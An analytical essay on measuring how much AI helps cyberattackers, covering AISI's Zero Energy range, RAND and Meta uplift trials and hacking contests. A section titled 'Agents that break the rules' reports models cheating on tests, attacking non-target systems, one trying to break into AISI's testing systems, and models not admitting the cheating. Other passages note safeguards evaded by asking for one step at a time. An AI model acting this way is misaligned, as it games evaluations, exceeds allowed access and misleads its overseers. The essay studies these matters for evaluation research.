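AISI built its next ranges to be harder. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one of them, Zero Energy, as a test of whether a model can find and exploit a way through a company network that has passed a security design review. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate areas for corporate systems, management and research. Its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and its machines run automatic protection software. The security company SpecterOps helped to build the range, and the NCSC helped to review its design.

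The agents started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told them only to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in the research area.

Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. All 12 runs were also on the same network, so the model could succeed much less often on a different one.

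GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These costs would deter few attackers. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The set-up error was in the network's router. It let the models reach protected internal servers directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first. Because they could skip that part of the attack chain, the result doesn't show how they would have done on it. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security fixes. No person or AI was there to respond to an attack.

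AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But a novice without AI presumably has almost no chance of taking over such a network, so the result still implies that an unrestricted copy of either model would help a novice greatly in attacking a network like this one. The result does not imply this for experts.

Irregular has tested one of the same models, GPT-6 Astra, on real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Some were in widely used software and mobile devices. Finding new flaws is hard even for specialists, so AI has more room to help them with this than with routine tasks. But this was also a test of the model alone, and it doesn't show how many of those flaws a specialist would have found in the same time.

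### Agents that break the rules

An agent can also raise its score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task or against its rules. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the cheating rate of one of them, GPT-5.4, at 14.1 per cent. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the test software in case it leaked the answer.

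In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI used an AI monitor to find these attempts, and the monitor may have missed some. Questioning the models was unreliable, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Staff also review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes its scores, and as far as AISI knows, successful cheating hasn't inflated any of them. Other testers have had more trouble with cheating, which significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

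When an agent breaks a test's rules, the effect on uplift is harder to work out than the effect on the score. Taking the answer from the test software has no equivalent in a real attack, so it makes the agent look more useful than it is. But a criminal isn't bound by those rules and might want an agent that looks up a known solution or breaks into a neighbouring system. Testers who discard every rule-breaking run may therefore slightly understate how much the agent could help an attacker.

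### Omissions that make a score overstate uplift

An agent's score includes tasks that its user could have done without it, which for an expert might be most of them. RAND's retest avoids this problem because people had already attempted the same challenges. Contests that both agents and human teams enter also avoid it.

Testing a model with its safeguards off also inflates its score, though this matters less for open models, which people can download and run without the developer's controls. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A closed model's score without safeguards may therefore be a fair forecast of what anyone could do with an open model some months later.

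The lack of defenders also inflates scores. An agent that can try things for 15 hours without anyone responding doesn't need to be careful, but a real security team might lock it out in the first hour. This matters less for attacks on small organisations, many of which have nobody watching their networks.

Most tests also end before an attacker would profit. On Zero Energy the agent only had to gain control, not find valuable data or make money from it. In the five-step model, a novice using an agent that never failed at the three technical steps would still have only a 64 per cent chance of completing the attack, because the novice would have to choose the target and make the money, with an 80 per cent chance of success at each (0.8²).

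The simplified Zero Energy network could be easier or harder to attack than a real company's. It was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that companies accumulate. A larger network takes longer to search, but forgotten machines and careless staff give an attacker more ways in.

### Omissions that make a score understate uplift

An agent working alone gets no human help when it is stuck. Zorz reports that AISI said human steering, a better scaffold or a bigger budget could improve the Zero Energy results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on that range, but it might still have found flaws or written tools that a specialist attacking the same network could use.

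Testers sometimes deliberately hold scores down. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold because, without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Such restrictions make models easier to compare, but attackers have no reason to accept them.

Once a model succeeds every time, its score can't rise further, even if attacks keep getting cheaper. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100 per cent on the Zero Energy runs they completed, but the newer model's median run cost 61 per cent less and took 64 per cent less time. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 median runs of GPT-6 Astra or 59 of GPT-6.2 Astra.

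## Controlled trials of people with and without AI, and the same tasks given to an agent

To measure uplift directly, researchers have to give similar people the same kind of task with and without AI. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, tried this in June 2023 for *Hacking with AI* (2024). People with different amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games with either ChatGPT or search engines. Meta's 2024 experiment for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* is a more useful starting point because Meta published separate figures for experts and novices and also tested its model alone.

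### Meta's experiment

In Meta's trial, 62 volunteers attacked practice machines on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service. They spent an hour on one challenge without AI, then an hour on another of similar difficulty, during which they could ask Llama 3 405B for help in a chat window. Meta recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed (such as scanning the network, finding a flaw and exploiting it) and how long each phase took.

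With Llama, novices completed 22 per cent more phases and spent about 9 minutes less on each. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases and saved less than 2 minutes on each. Neither group's results were statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase in either hour. The 22 per cent is a relative increase in phases completed, not a rise of 22 percentage points in the success rate. For example, an increase in the average from 2 phases to 2.44 would be a 22 per cent gain even if nobody finished the attack.

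Everyone worked without AI first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Llama from the effect of an hour's practice. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* lists this problem and two others that may have made Llama look less helpful. Some volunteers were short of time in the second hour because they had meetings, and some let Llama finish long answers they didn't need so that the observers would have the complete text. The 22 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low.

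Meta could have given half the volunteers the AI in the first hour and the other half in the second, so that practice helped equally with and without the AI. However, people who start with the AI may remember what they learned from it when they later work without it. Using a separate group for each condition avoids this problem but takes more participants.

Meta tested two Llama 3 models as agents, and neither could break into the target Windows server. Over 85 runs, they tried to carry out the phases of a ransomware attack. They were good at finding open ports and network services, and sometimes identified a flaw, but every attempt to exploit one failed. One expert in the human study similarly said that Llama, as an assistant, judged possible next steps well but was poor at picking specific exploits.

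The agents never got in, so the delegation floor, meaning what a novice could achieve by handing over the whole attack, is zero. Any benefit to the novices must therefore have come from help with parts of the attack. The comparison is loose because the people and the agents attacked different machines. Meta also used simple prompts for the agents and acknowledged that a skilled user might have got better results from them.

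### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned RAND to run a larger, better-designed trial. RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants AI chat assistants and put the rest in control groups without AI. Random assignment makes the groups likely to have similar skill and motivation, so if one does much better, AI is probably the reason.

AISI wanted to study attackers below expert level, so the participants were novices and technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They had up to eight hours to work on three attack chains of differing difficulty, made up of challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI assistants included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The oldest model was about half a year old when the trial began.

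On the easiest chain, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than those without it. For technical participants, the gain was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster.

Aguirre and colleagues describe all of this as limited evidence. The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the larger estimates for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps the least skilled people most.

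### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur by chance alone less than 5 per cent of the time. In a small trial, the difference can easily miss this threshold even when AI helps.

In an invented example with groups of roughly the size RAND could have had, 8 of 40 novices finish the easiest chain without AI, and 15 of another 40 finish it with AI. The success uplift is 17.5 percentage points, close to RAND's figure. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −2 to 37 points. That range includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant. A true gain of 30 points would fit the data as well as a gain of 5.

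A trial's power is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. If AI raised completion from 20 to 38 per cent, a trial with 40 people in each group would give a significant result only a little over 40 per cent of the time. To reach the usual target of 80 per cent, it would need nearly 100 people in each group. A smaller rise from 40 to 45 per cent, similar to the gain for technical participants, would take about 1,500 people in each group to detect with the same power.

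The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the uncertainty in both estimates. With four groups of 40, the 13-point difference between their gains would have a margin of error of about 29 points either way. So the trial is weak evidence that chat assistants help novices more than technical participants, though this is plausible for other reasons.

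*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets an even stricter standard for new claims about cause and effect, counting a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.5 per cent of the time. In the example above, that would require about 165 people in each group. But under the guidelines, researchers should also report the size of an effect with its confidence interval, and put less weight on whether it passes a threshold. By that approach, RAND's best estimate of the gain for novices is 18 points, and "no uplift" is one of many possibilities the trial couldn't exclude.

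The result was not statistically significant, but it still shows that the chat assistants of 2025 did not turn most novices into competent attackers in eight hours. If they had raised novices' completion of the easiest chain from 20 to 80 per cent, even groups of 40 would almost certainly have been large enough to detect it.

### Chains that almost nobody finished

The harder chains have a different problem, called a floor effect (unrelated to the delegation floor). When nearly everyone fails a task, two groups' results will look the same even if one group is closer to succeeding.

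If all 78 or so people with AI had tried a hard chain and none had finished, their true success rate could still be almost 4 per cent. A trial of this size can't distinguish that from zero, but if 10,000 people with AI tried the same attack, that rate would mean almost 400 break-ins.

The five-step model shows how a completion rate near zero can hide progress. An AI that takes over one of the novice's three weak steps raises the chance of completing the attack only from 0.06 to 0.6 per cent. If 78 novices with this help took part in a trial, there would be a 64 per cent chance that none of them finished, in which case the completion rate would not show that the AI had helped.

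One remedy is to count the steps that people complete. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had the same difficulty, because few people in either group finished the core sequence. When the researchers analysed partial progress, they estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people through the intermediate steps.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues applied this approach to hacking, using eight tasks that an unskilled attacker might realistically attempt. They divided each task into steps that experts had confirmed were feasible. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts. Some novices had code written by AI models, and others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

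That is better evidence of uplift for novices than RAND's completion rates, but it isn't strong. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. The confidence interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected if the code made no difference. Che and colleagues put this down to having only eight tasks. The first result would probably not meet the stricter 0.5 per cent standard either.

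Their study also gives some support for skill-levelling. Among people who did tasks with and without AI, the code closed 47 per cent of the gap between weaker and top performers on average. Some of this could be luck, though. If researchers identify weaker performers by their results without AI, the group will include people who had a bad day and who would tend to do better on the next task anyway.

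### Help at the start, and time saved

RAND's novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than improving their performance on every task by the same amount.

The floor effect may explain part of this pattern. Someone stuck on the third question can't show any gain on the sixth, and those who do get that far are likely to be better than average. Chat assistants may also have given their best advice on the early questions. But it is also plausible that assistants help beginners get started. A person who has never used a command line can fail before reaching anything that requires hacking skill, and an assistant can explain what the tools are for and what to type first.

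Help with getting started matters little in a single attack if a later bottleneck remains. Its main effect could be on how many people try hacking and how long they keep at it, which is consistent with RAND's advice that companies prepare for more persistent attackers. The trial can't measure the whole effect because everyone in it had already agreed to take part. It leaves out people who would give up on the first evening by themselves but might continue with an assistant's help.

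The speed figures also need caution because they cover only people who finished, and random assignment doesn't make the finishers in each group alike. Suppose that without AI only the most able novices finish, in 4 hours. With AI they take 1 hour, but an equal number of less able novices now finish too, in 5 hours. The average time with AI is 3 hours, so AI appears to make people 1.33 times faster, although it made the able novices four times faster and enabled the others to finish. The figures can also overstate the speedup if AI leads slower people to give up.

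RAND's estimate that novices were 2.2 times faster with AI could therefore be too low or too high, even apart from the small numbers. If it is right, a novice who can already complete an easy attack could attempt about twice as many in the same time. Most people would guess a smaller gain from the completion results.

### Refusals

Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them at least once. Of those people, 40 per cent needed three or more follow-up messages, which is about one in five of everyone with AI, or roughly 16 people. Aguirre and colleagues report that refusals made participants less efficient, but many evidently got an answer by asking again.

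Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when asked for one small step at a time. The same models recognised the safety concerns when asked about them separately. A request for a single step often looks harmless, because programmers and system administrators need the same code for ordinary work. In computer-based biology, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

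These results are compatible if refusals depend on how people ask. A model may refuse a novice who describes the whole attack but help a more knowledgeable person who asks for one step at a time. Refusals would then reduce uplift most for the least skilled people. RAND's figures can't confirm this, but Che and colleagues had already divided the tasks into steps, so their refusal rates may not apply to novices.

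Refusals also make it harder to compare a trial's results with the score of an agent working alone. AISI tested its agents with safeguards off, whereas RAND's participants had to deal with the safeguards. The trial therefore estimates what an ordinary user could gain from a model with its safeguards on. Someone with an open model, or a reliable way around the safeguards, might have gained more from equally capable AI.

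### The same challenges given to an agent

In the April 2026 retest, Sperisen and colleagues ran two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its models write and run code on a computer. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers did little apart from stepping in when a process hung.

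Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, including the harder ones that almost nobody in the trial finished in eight hours. They acknowledge that installing it may put off some people without technical skills, but add that a chat assistant can help them install it.

This is strong evidence of what the agent could do, and it is reasonable to infer that novices could get similar results with it. If the prompts needed no expertise, a novice could have written them. Both models were publicly available, so their usual safeguards were presumably on, and they still solved every task. A novice would also find it easy to recognise success.

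But no novices took part in the retest. The researchers knew that the challenges could be solved, and they could recognise a hung process and get the agent going again. A novice might wait for an hour, or conclude that the attack was impossible. Researchers would also need to know how often the agent's runs succeed to judge how much a novice could rely on it.

One model also used progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. At least one run therefore had a head start, so its reported time and cost may be too low. Testers can prevent this by resetting the machines before each run.

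The challenges were fairly easy by the standards of agent tests, since Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network. They also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests should include active defenders, who may also be getting better with AI.

### Separating the model, the interface and the person

Between the trial and the retest, RAND replaced models from 2025 with models from 2026, replaced a chat window with an agent, and removed the person who had to understand and carry out the advice. Any one of these changes could have caused the difference in results, or it could have taken all three.

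A trial could separate them by testing the combinations that RAND left out. Each row of this table is a separate group of participants or runs, and every group attempts the same challenges.

| AI model | How the AI is used | Who directs the work | Has RAND tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary tools only | Novice | Yes, in the trial |
| 2025 | Chat assistant | Novice | Yes, in the trial |
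| 2026 | Chat assistant | Novice | No |
| 2025 | Agent | Novice | No |
| 2026 | Agent | Novice | No |
| 2025 | Agent | Nobody, after a fixed prompt | No |
| 2026 | Agent | Nobody, after a fixed prompt | Nearly, in the retest |

If novices did much better with a 2026 chat assistant than with a 2025 one, the difference would be due to the model. If novices did better with a 2026 agent than with a 2026 chat assistant, the difference would be due to the interface. If the 2026 agent did better alone than with a novice directing it, the novice would be making its results worse.

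The effects of a better model and an agent interface may not add up. Suppose 5 per cent of novices finish a hard chain with a 2025 chat assistant. A better model might raise this to 15 per cent, and so might an agent running the old model, while an agent running the new model raises it to 90 per cent. Most of the gain would then come from combining the two, and it could not be divided into a share for the model and a share for the interface. Only a trial with all four combinations of model and interface could detect this.

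The cheapest test not yet done is to run a 2025 model as an agent on RAND's challenges, without human participants, if the model is still available. If it solved them all, the model already had the ability during the trial, but the participants couldn't make use of it. If it failed, the newer model must have been essential to the retest's success.

The trial's models seem more likely to have failed, at least on the harder chains. They were older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out soon after the trial began and had an 80 per cent time horizon of only 16 minutes in AISI's results. They might have solved the harder chains occasionally, but probably not every time, unless those chains would take an expert only a few minutes.

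Biology also provides evidence that the model matters when the interface stays the same. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of what participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had asked their chat assistants. The trial's original result had seemed to support the view that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from laboratory work. The new analysis shows that the assistants had also frequently given wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate.

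If RAND kept the conversations from its hacking trial, it could similarly put the participants' questions to a newer model and have experts mark the old and new answers. This would show how much the advice had improved, but not whether novices could have followed it.

The closest comparison between agents and chatbots comes from ordinary programming. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a study of 59 computer science students, some of whom used a coding agent and others a chatbot. The agent users were more productive, and their results depended less on background skill. In the first task, they wrote about 6 prompts on average, compared with nearly 12 for the chatbot users. If hacking works the same way, agents should help novices more than chatbots do.

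But the agent users understood less of the code, which made it harder to extend in a second task. They wrote about 7 prompts in that task, while the chatbot users wrote about 5. A novice hacker could have the same trouble when an agent gets stuck halfway through an attack. The students averaged more than five years of coding experience, so they weren't novices by the standards of RAND's trial.

The person's effect is the hardest to predict. In experiments outside security, people have often made an AI's results worse by overruling it. An agent that finishes in under an hour gives a person less chance to do this than a chat assistant consulted over eight hours. I would guess that a novice who mostly leaves the agent alone does nearly as well as the agent did alone in the retest.

 

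As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have given novices a hacking agent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is the nearest thing, a case study of one undergraduate with no hacking experience who attempted challenges using an agent framework called Cybersecurity AI. It used results from a national competition as the benchmark, and combined performance figures with the student's reflections on learning and working with the AI. A study of one person without a control group can reveal practical problems, such as relying on the agent too much, but can't be used to estimate uplift.

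A randomised trial of agents might not need many people, because the expected effect is large. If 5 per cent of novices finished a hard chain without AI and 80 per cent finished it with an agent, a trial with ten people in each group would produce a significant result more than nine times in ten. Separating the effects of the model and the interface would take larger groups if either effect were modest.

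The researchers would have to keep the model version fixed throughout and check that nobody in the control group was using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends both, and advises treating each result as evidence about one particular combination of people, tasks and AI. The researchers would also need harder challenges than RAND's. If the agent solves every challenge within an hour, nearly every novice who has it may succeed, and the trial couldn't show whether a better model or a more skilled user would improve the results.

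## Hacking competitions: assisted teams, unassisted teams and agents

There has been no trial of agents, and hacking competitions are the nearest substitute. Hundreds of people attempt the same new challenges under a time limit, some with AI and some without. But contestants choose whether and how to use AI, so when AI-assisted teams do better, the reason may be that stronger or more motivated people chose to use it.

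### Students and agents on one scoreboard

The most informative contest so far ran for 24 hours on an American university campus. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, covers 41 of the 95 contestants. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges, worth 7,700 points in total, so that nobody could look up the solutions.

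The 41 could use CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers built on three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. Its logs contain 2,299 messages.

The researchers also gave the challenges to four agents. They ran each agent with all three models and scored the 12 set-ups as if they were teams. The best was a proprietary agent running Sonnet 4.5, which solved 12 of the 17 challenges for about $95. Its 4,900 points would have put it second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues report that it ran for about four hours, but their average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours. The four-hour figure may leave out the challenges the agent failed.

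Most of the set-ups did much worse. On average they solved a third of the challenges, compared with a quarter for the human teams. With Sonnet 4.5, the number solved ranged from 3 to 12, an autonomous score of 18 to 71 per cent, depending on the software around the model. The two weaker agents made the model work through special commands or a fixed set of tools, while the two stronger ones let it use an ordinary terminal and install whatever it needed. Even the best agent solved only three challenges when it used a weaker model, Haiku 3.5.

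An agent won another live contest, at Florida State University in November 2025. It scored 215 points, and the next two teams, both human, scored 205 and 200. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), which describes the agent, reports that identical runs gave different results on 5 of 15 test challenges. Given that variation, the agent could easily have finished behind the team it beat by ten points.

The students and the agents in the William & Mary contest had the same models so, unlike in RAND's retest, a better model can't explain why the best agent beat nearly every team. Opus 4.1, which was also one of the chat assistants in RAND's trial, solved 10 of the 17 challenges when it ran in the best agent. This suggests that some of RAND's participants had a more capable model than their results indicated, although the two sets of challenges were different.

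### What the students did with the assistant

Before the contest, 80 per cent of the students expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and 61 per cent expected to refine solutions with it. During the contest, they mostly delegated the work to it, most commonly by pasting in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

The students still had to run the assistant's commands themselves, so the assistant had to wait for them. The median time between its suggestion and the student's reply with the output was 23 seconds. Students rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions and contributed little judgement. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought these students were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

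The AI also depended on the students for information about each challenge, because it could see only what they typed or pasted. One high-scoring team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, and passed on intermediate results. Weaker teams often left out such details. The AI would then settle on a wrong approach, and the student would follow it through a series of failed steps.

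When some of the weakest teams asked the model to solve a whole challenge, they followed 23 per cent of those requests with the same request, usually with no new information and in the same conversation. The repeats weren't independent attempts, because the model could still see its earlier failed answer. Tang and colleagues give the repeats a success rate of 13 per cent, but their appendix defines that figure as the share that ended in failure, so the actual success rate is unclear.

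Students with more AI experience succeeded in 62 per cent of episodes, compared with 27 per cent for those with less. An episode is one task that a student gave the assistant, which could be a small part of a challenge. These rates exclude the roughly one-third of episodes with an unclear outcome. The more experienced students gave more context and more often worked through a problem in stages.

Students with little security knowledge did much better if they had a lot of AI experience. Of those with that experience, 64 per cent achieved middling or high scores and 91 per cent solved more than one challenge. Among students with neither, 85 per cent solved one challenge or none. This may not mean that skill with AI can replace skill in security. The percentages for the first group imply that it had only 11 people, and the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said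 they had solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than ten has practised hacking as well as prompting, so the two kinds of skill are hard to separate.

One student who reported no security experience took a different approach, repeatedly asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers to set it better tasks. The student finished second among the contestants with no experience, and said afterwards that the main difficulty had been not knowing what to ask.

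Teams could delegate whole challenges to the AI and still score well. The higher-scoring teams tended to do this early, probably to collect the easy points, and then split the harder challenges into smaller tasks. The lower-scoring teams tended to start with smaller requests and ask for more at once as they got stuck.

The logs also help show whether refusals hold back the least skilled people most, which RAND's trial left open. Novice AI users received 91 per cent of the refusals. One had asked for a target's social security number without explaining that it was part of a puzzle. But the logs contain only 19 refusals in total, so refusals can't explain much of the difference in results.

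Better prompting would not have closed the whole gap between the students and the best agent. Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions during 2025, including picoCTF, a large contest for beginners. In picoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while an Anthropic researcher was relaying the challenges through a chat window, and did much better once it had a computer with standard hacking tools. The researcher presumably knew how to prompt Claude, so the chat window must have been part of the reason for the slow progress.

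*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in contests where teams could chat with a model, build an agent or combine the two. Agents and combinations completed more of the challenges that needed repeated testing and tool use than chat alone. The organisers gave extra credit for autonomous entries, though, which may have encouraged the more ambitious teams to build agents.

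### What people could still add

Tang and colleagues conclude that people kept an edge in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Their figure of 10.47 percentage points is the sum of the differences on three challenges. The average edge was small, with human teams solving 20 per cent of these challenges and the agent set-ups 17 per cent. The two best set-ups solved two of the three. People had a much bigger lead on one of the cryptography challenges, which 63 per cent of human teams and a third of the set-ups solved.

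One of the reverse-engineering challenges better illustrates what a person can contribute. Apparently only one human team solved it, and no agent did. The program needed a graphical display, which the best agent's computer didn't have, and the agent used up its budget trying to make the program run. Its developers then tried again in a mode that lets a person step in. The person told the agent to study the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code, while the agent did the rest.

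With help like this, the agent solved two of the five challenges it had failed, and its score rose to 5,700, higher than any human team's. Comparing that score with the human teams' isn't fair, because the developers already knew which challenges the agent had failed and had extra time to work on them. But the result fits the step-by-step model, since the helper removed a bottleneck. The helper had experience of reverse engineering, and a novice might not have noticed that the agent was stuck on the wrong problem.

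### How far the student contest measures uplift

The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the models helped the students, or by how much. The other 54 contestants can't serve as a control group because they may have used AI tools of their own. The results do show that most students got less out of the models than a good agent did.

The agents had some advantages besides their tools. They got up to three attempts at each challenge, with a bigger budget each time, and for one agent the researchers reported only the result from the best of six prompts. The extra attempts probably mattered less than the tools, since the students could try again as often as they liked within 24 hours. The developers of the best agent ran it themselves, so its score partly reflects their skill in setting it up.

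The sample was a small group of students who had chosen to spend a day and a night hacking. One researcher classified all the conversations, then reclassified some of them three weeks later to check for consistency. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which shows in simple counts such as how rarely anyone rejected a command.

### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, in November 2025, was much larger and did include people working without AI. The company's briefing for security executives, *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams. Both groups had 72 hours for the same 36 challenges. Seventy-three per cent of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one, compared with 46 per cent of the human-only teams.

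The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the unassisted teams. Among the top 5 per cent of each group, it was only 1.69 times as high. The best unassisted team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

These multiples are averages of ratios, which can mislead because a challenge that hardly anyone solves counts as much as one that hundreds of teams solve. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40 per cent of the time and unassisted teams 20 per cent, a ratio of 2. On a harder challenge the rates are 5 and 1 per cent, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.5, although the AI-assisted teams solved only 2.1 times as many challenges overall.

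The briefing also gives average solve rates for teams that solved at least one challenge: 27 per cent with AI assistance and 16 per cent without. Including the teams that solved nothing, the averages are roughly 20 and 7 per cent. Overall, the AI-assisted teams solved about 2.7 times as many challenges per team, a gap of 12 percentage points in solve rate.

These results don't measure uplift in the strict sense, because the teams chose their own group. NeuroGrid was in effect two contests, a human-only event and an AI event. In *Neurogrid CTF*, a write-up of the human-only event, diemoeve describes entering alone and finishing in the top four, so at least one human "team" was a single person. More than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved none, which suggests that many were beginners or lost interest. The AI event offered $50,000 in AI credits as prizes, and entrants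 had to connect an agent to the contest's systems before they could start. People who could do that were probably more skilled or more committed than the average human-only entrant.

It is also unclear how much the people in the AI-assisted teams did. Hack The Box describes these teams as having a human in the loop. But 0ca, who came fifth in the AI event, called it an AI-only competition in *Neurogrid CTF* (2025) and said his own role was "purely supervisory". He started the agents, watched for them to stop, and encouraged them to try something else when they gave up. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which describes the winning agent, also presents the event as a contest between autonomous systems. If most entries were like these, NeuroGrid mainly compared agents with people and provides less evidence about what AI adds to a person's own work.

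Cost limited at least one of the agents. 0ca began with a free model and moved only gradually to stronger ones. On the last day he tried a new agent, which solved four more challenges, two of them hard. He thought he should have used the best models from the start. If everyone had used them from the start, the gap between the best human team and the AI-assisted teams might have been smaller.

### Two headlines from one contest

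Two articles on NeuroGrid gave opposite accounts of who gains most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that the benefits went to the strongest teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Both accurately described part of Hack The Box's results, but the first relied on speed and the second on the ratio of solve rates.

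| Measure of the AI-assisted teams' advantage | All active teams | Top 5% of each group | Where the advantage is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of solve rates | 3.2 | 1.69 | Whole field |
| Difference in solve rates (rough estimate) | 12 points | 35 points | Top teams |
| Speed on solved challenges | 1.4 times as fast | 4.1 times as fast | Top teams |

The middle row is an estimate from the published figures. The top five AI entrants each found between 84 and 91 per cent of the flags. If the top AI-assisted teams solved about 85 per cent of the challenges, and that was 1.69 times the rate of the top human teams, the human teams solved about 50 per cent. The difference is about 35 percentage points, nearly three times the gap for the whole field. So even on success alone, the answer depends on whether one divides the rates or subtracts them. The ratio is bound to shrink as the human teams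 get better, because nobody can solve more than 100 per cent.

Challenge difficulty has the same effect. Hack The Box says that AI's advantage peaked on medium challenges, at 3.89 times the human solve rate, compared with 2.40 times on very easy ones. But on the very easy challenges, AI-assisted teams had a solve rate of 42.6 per cent against 19.1 per cent for unassisted teams, a lead of more than 23 percentage points, compared with 14 points on the easy ones.

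The speed figures are harder to interpret because, as in RAND's trial, they cover only those who finished. If AI helps weak teams to finish at all, their slow times can raise the average. AI therefore didn't necessarily hinder the lower-performing teams, although Hack The Box said in a press release that those using it were 12.5 per cent slower. Across the whole field, the briefing says AI-assisted teams were 43 per cent faster, while Help Net Security says they were marginally slower.

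Some of the speed at the top of the rankings probably came from running agents in parallel. 0ca ran them on six machines, and the winning agent solved 15 challenges in the first hour. A small human team can't divide its attention like that. Parallel work still lets an attacker get more done, but it doesn't mean an expert with AI would finish any single challenge four times faster.

A more basic problem with all three rows is that Hack The Box chose the top 5 per cent by their contest results, without testing anyone's skill beforehand. That makes about six AI-assisted teams and 48 human-only teams. The six may have been expert hackers, or competent programmers with good agents and enough money to run them. To find out what AI does for experts, researchers would have to identify the experts first and then compare those with AI to those without.

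Hack The Box sells security training, and its briefing recommends that companies train their staff in both security and the use of AI. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the briefing's account of "early career", "mid career" and "elite" workers, since nobody recorded the contestants' careers and the labels come from their places on the scoreboard. It is not a reason to doubt the counts of solved challenges.

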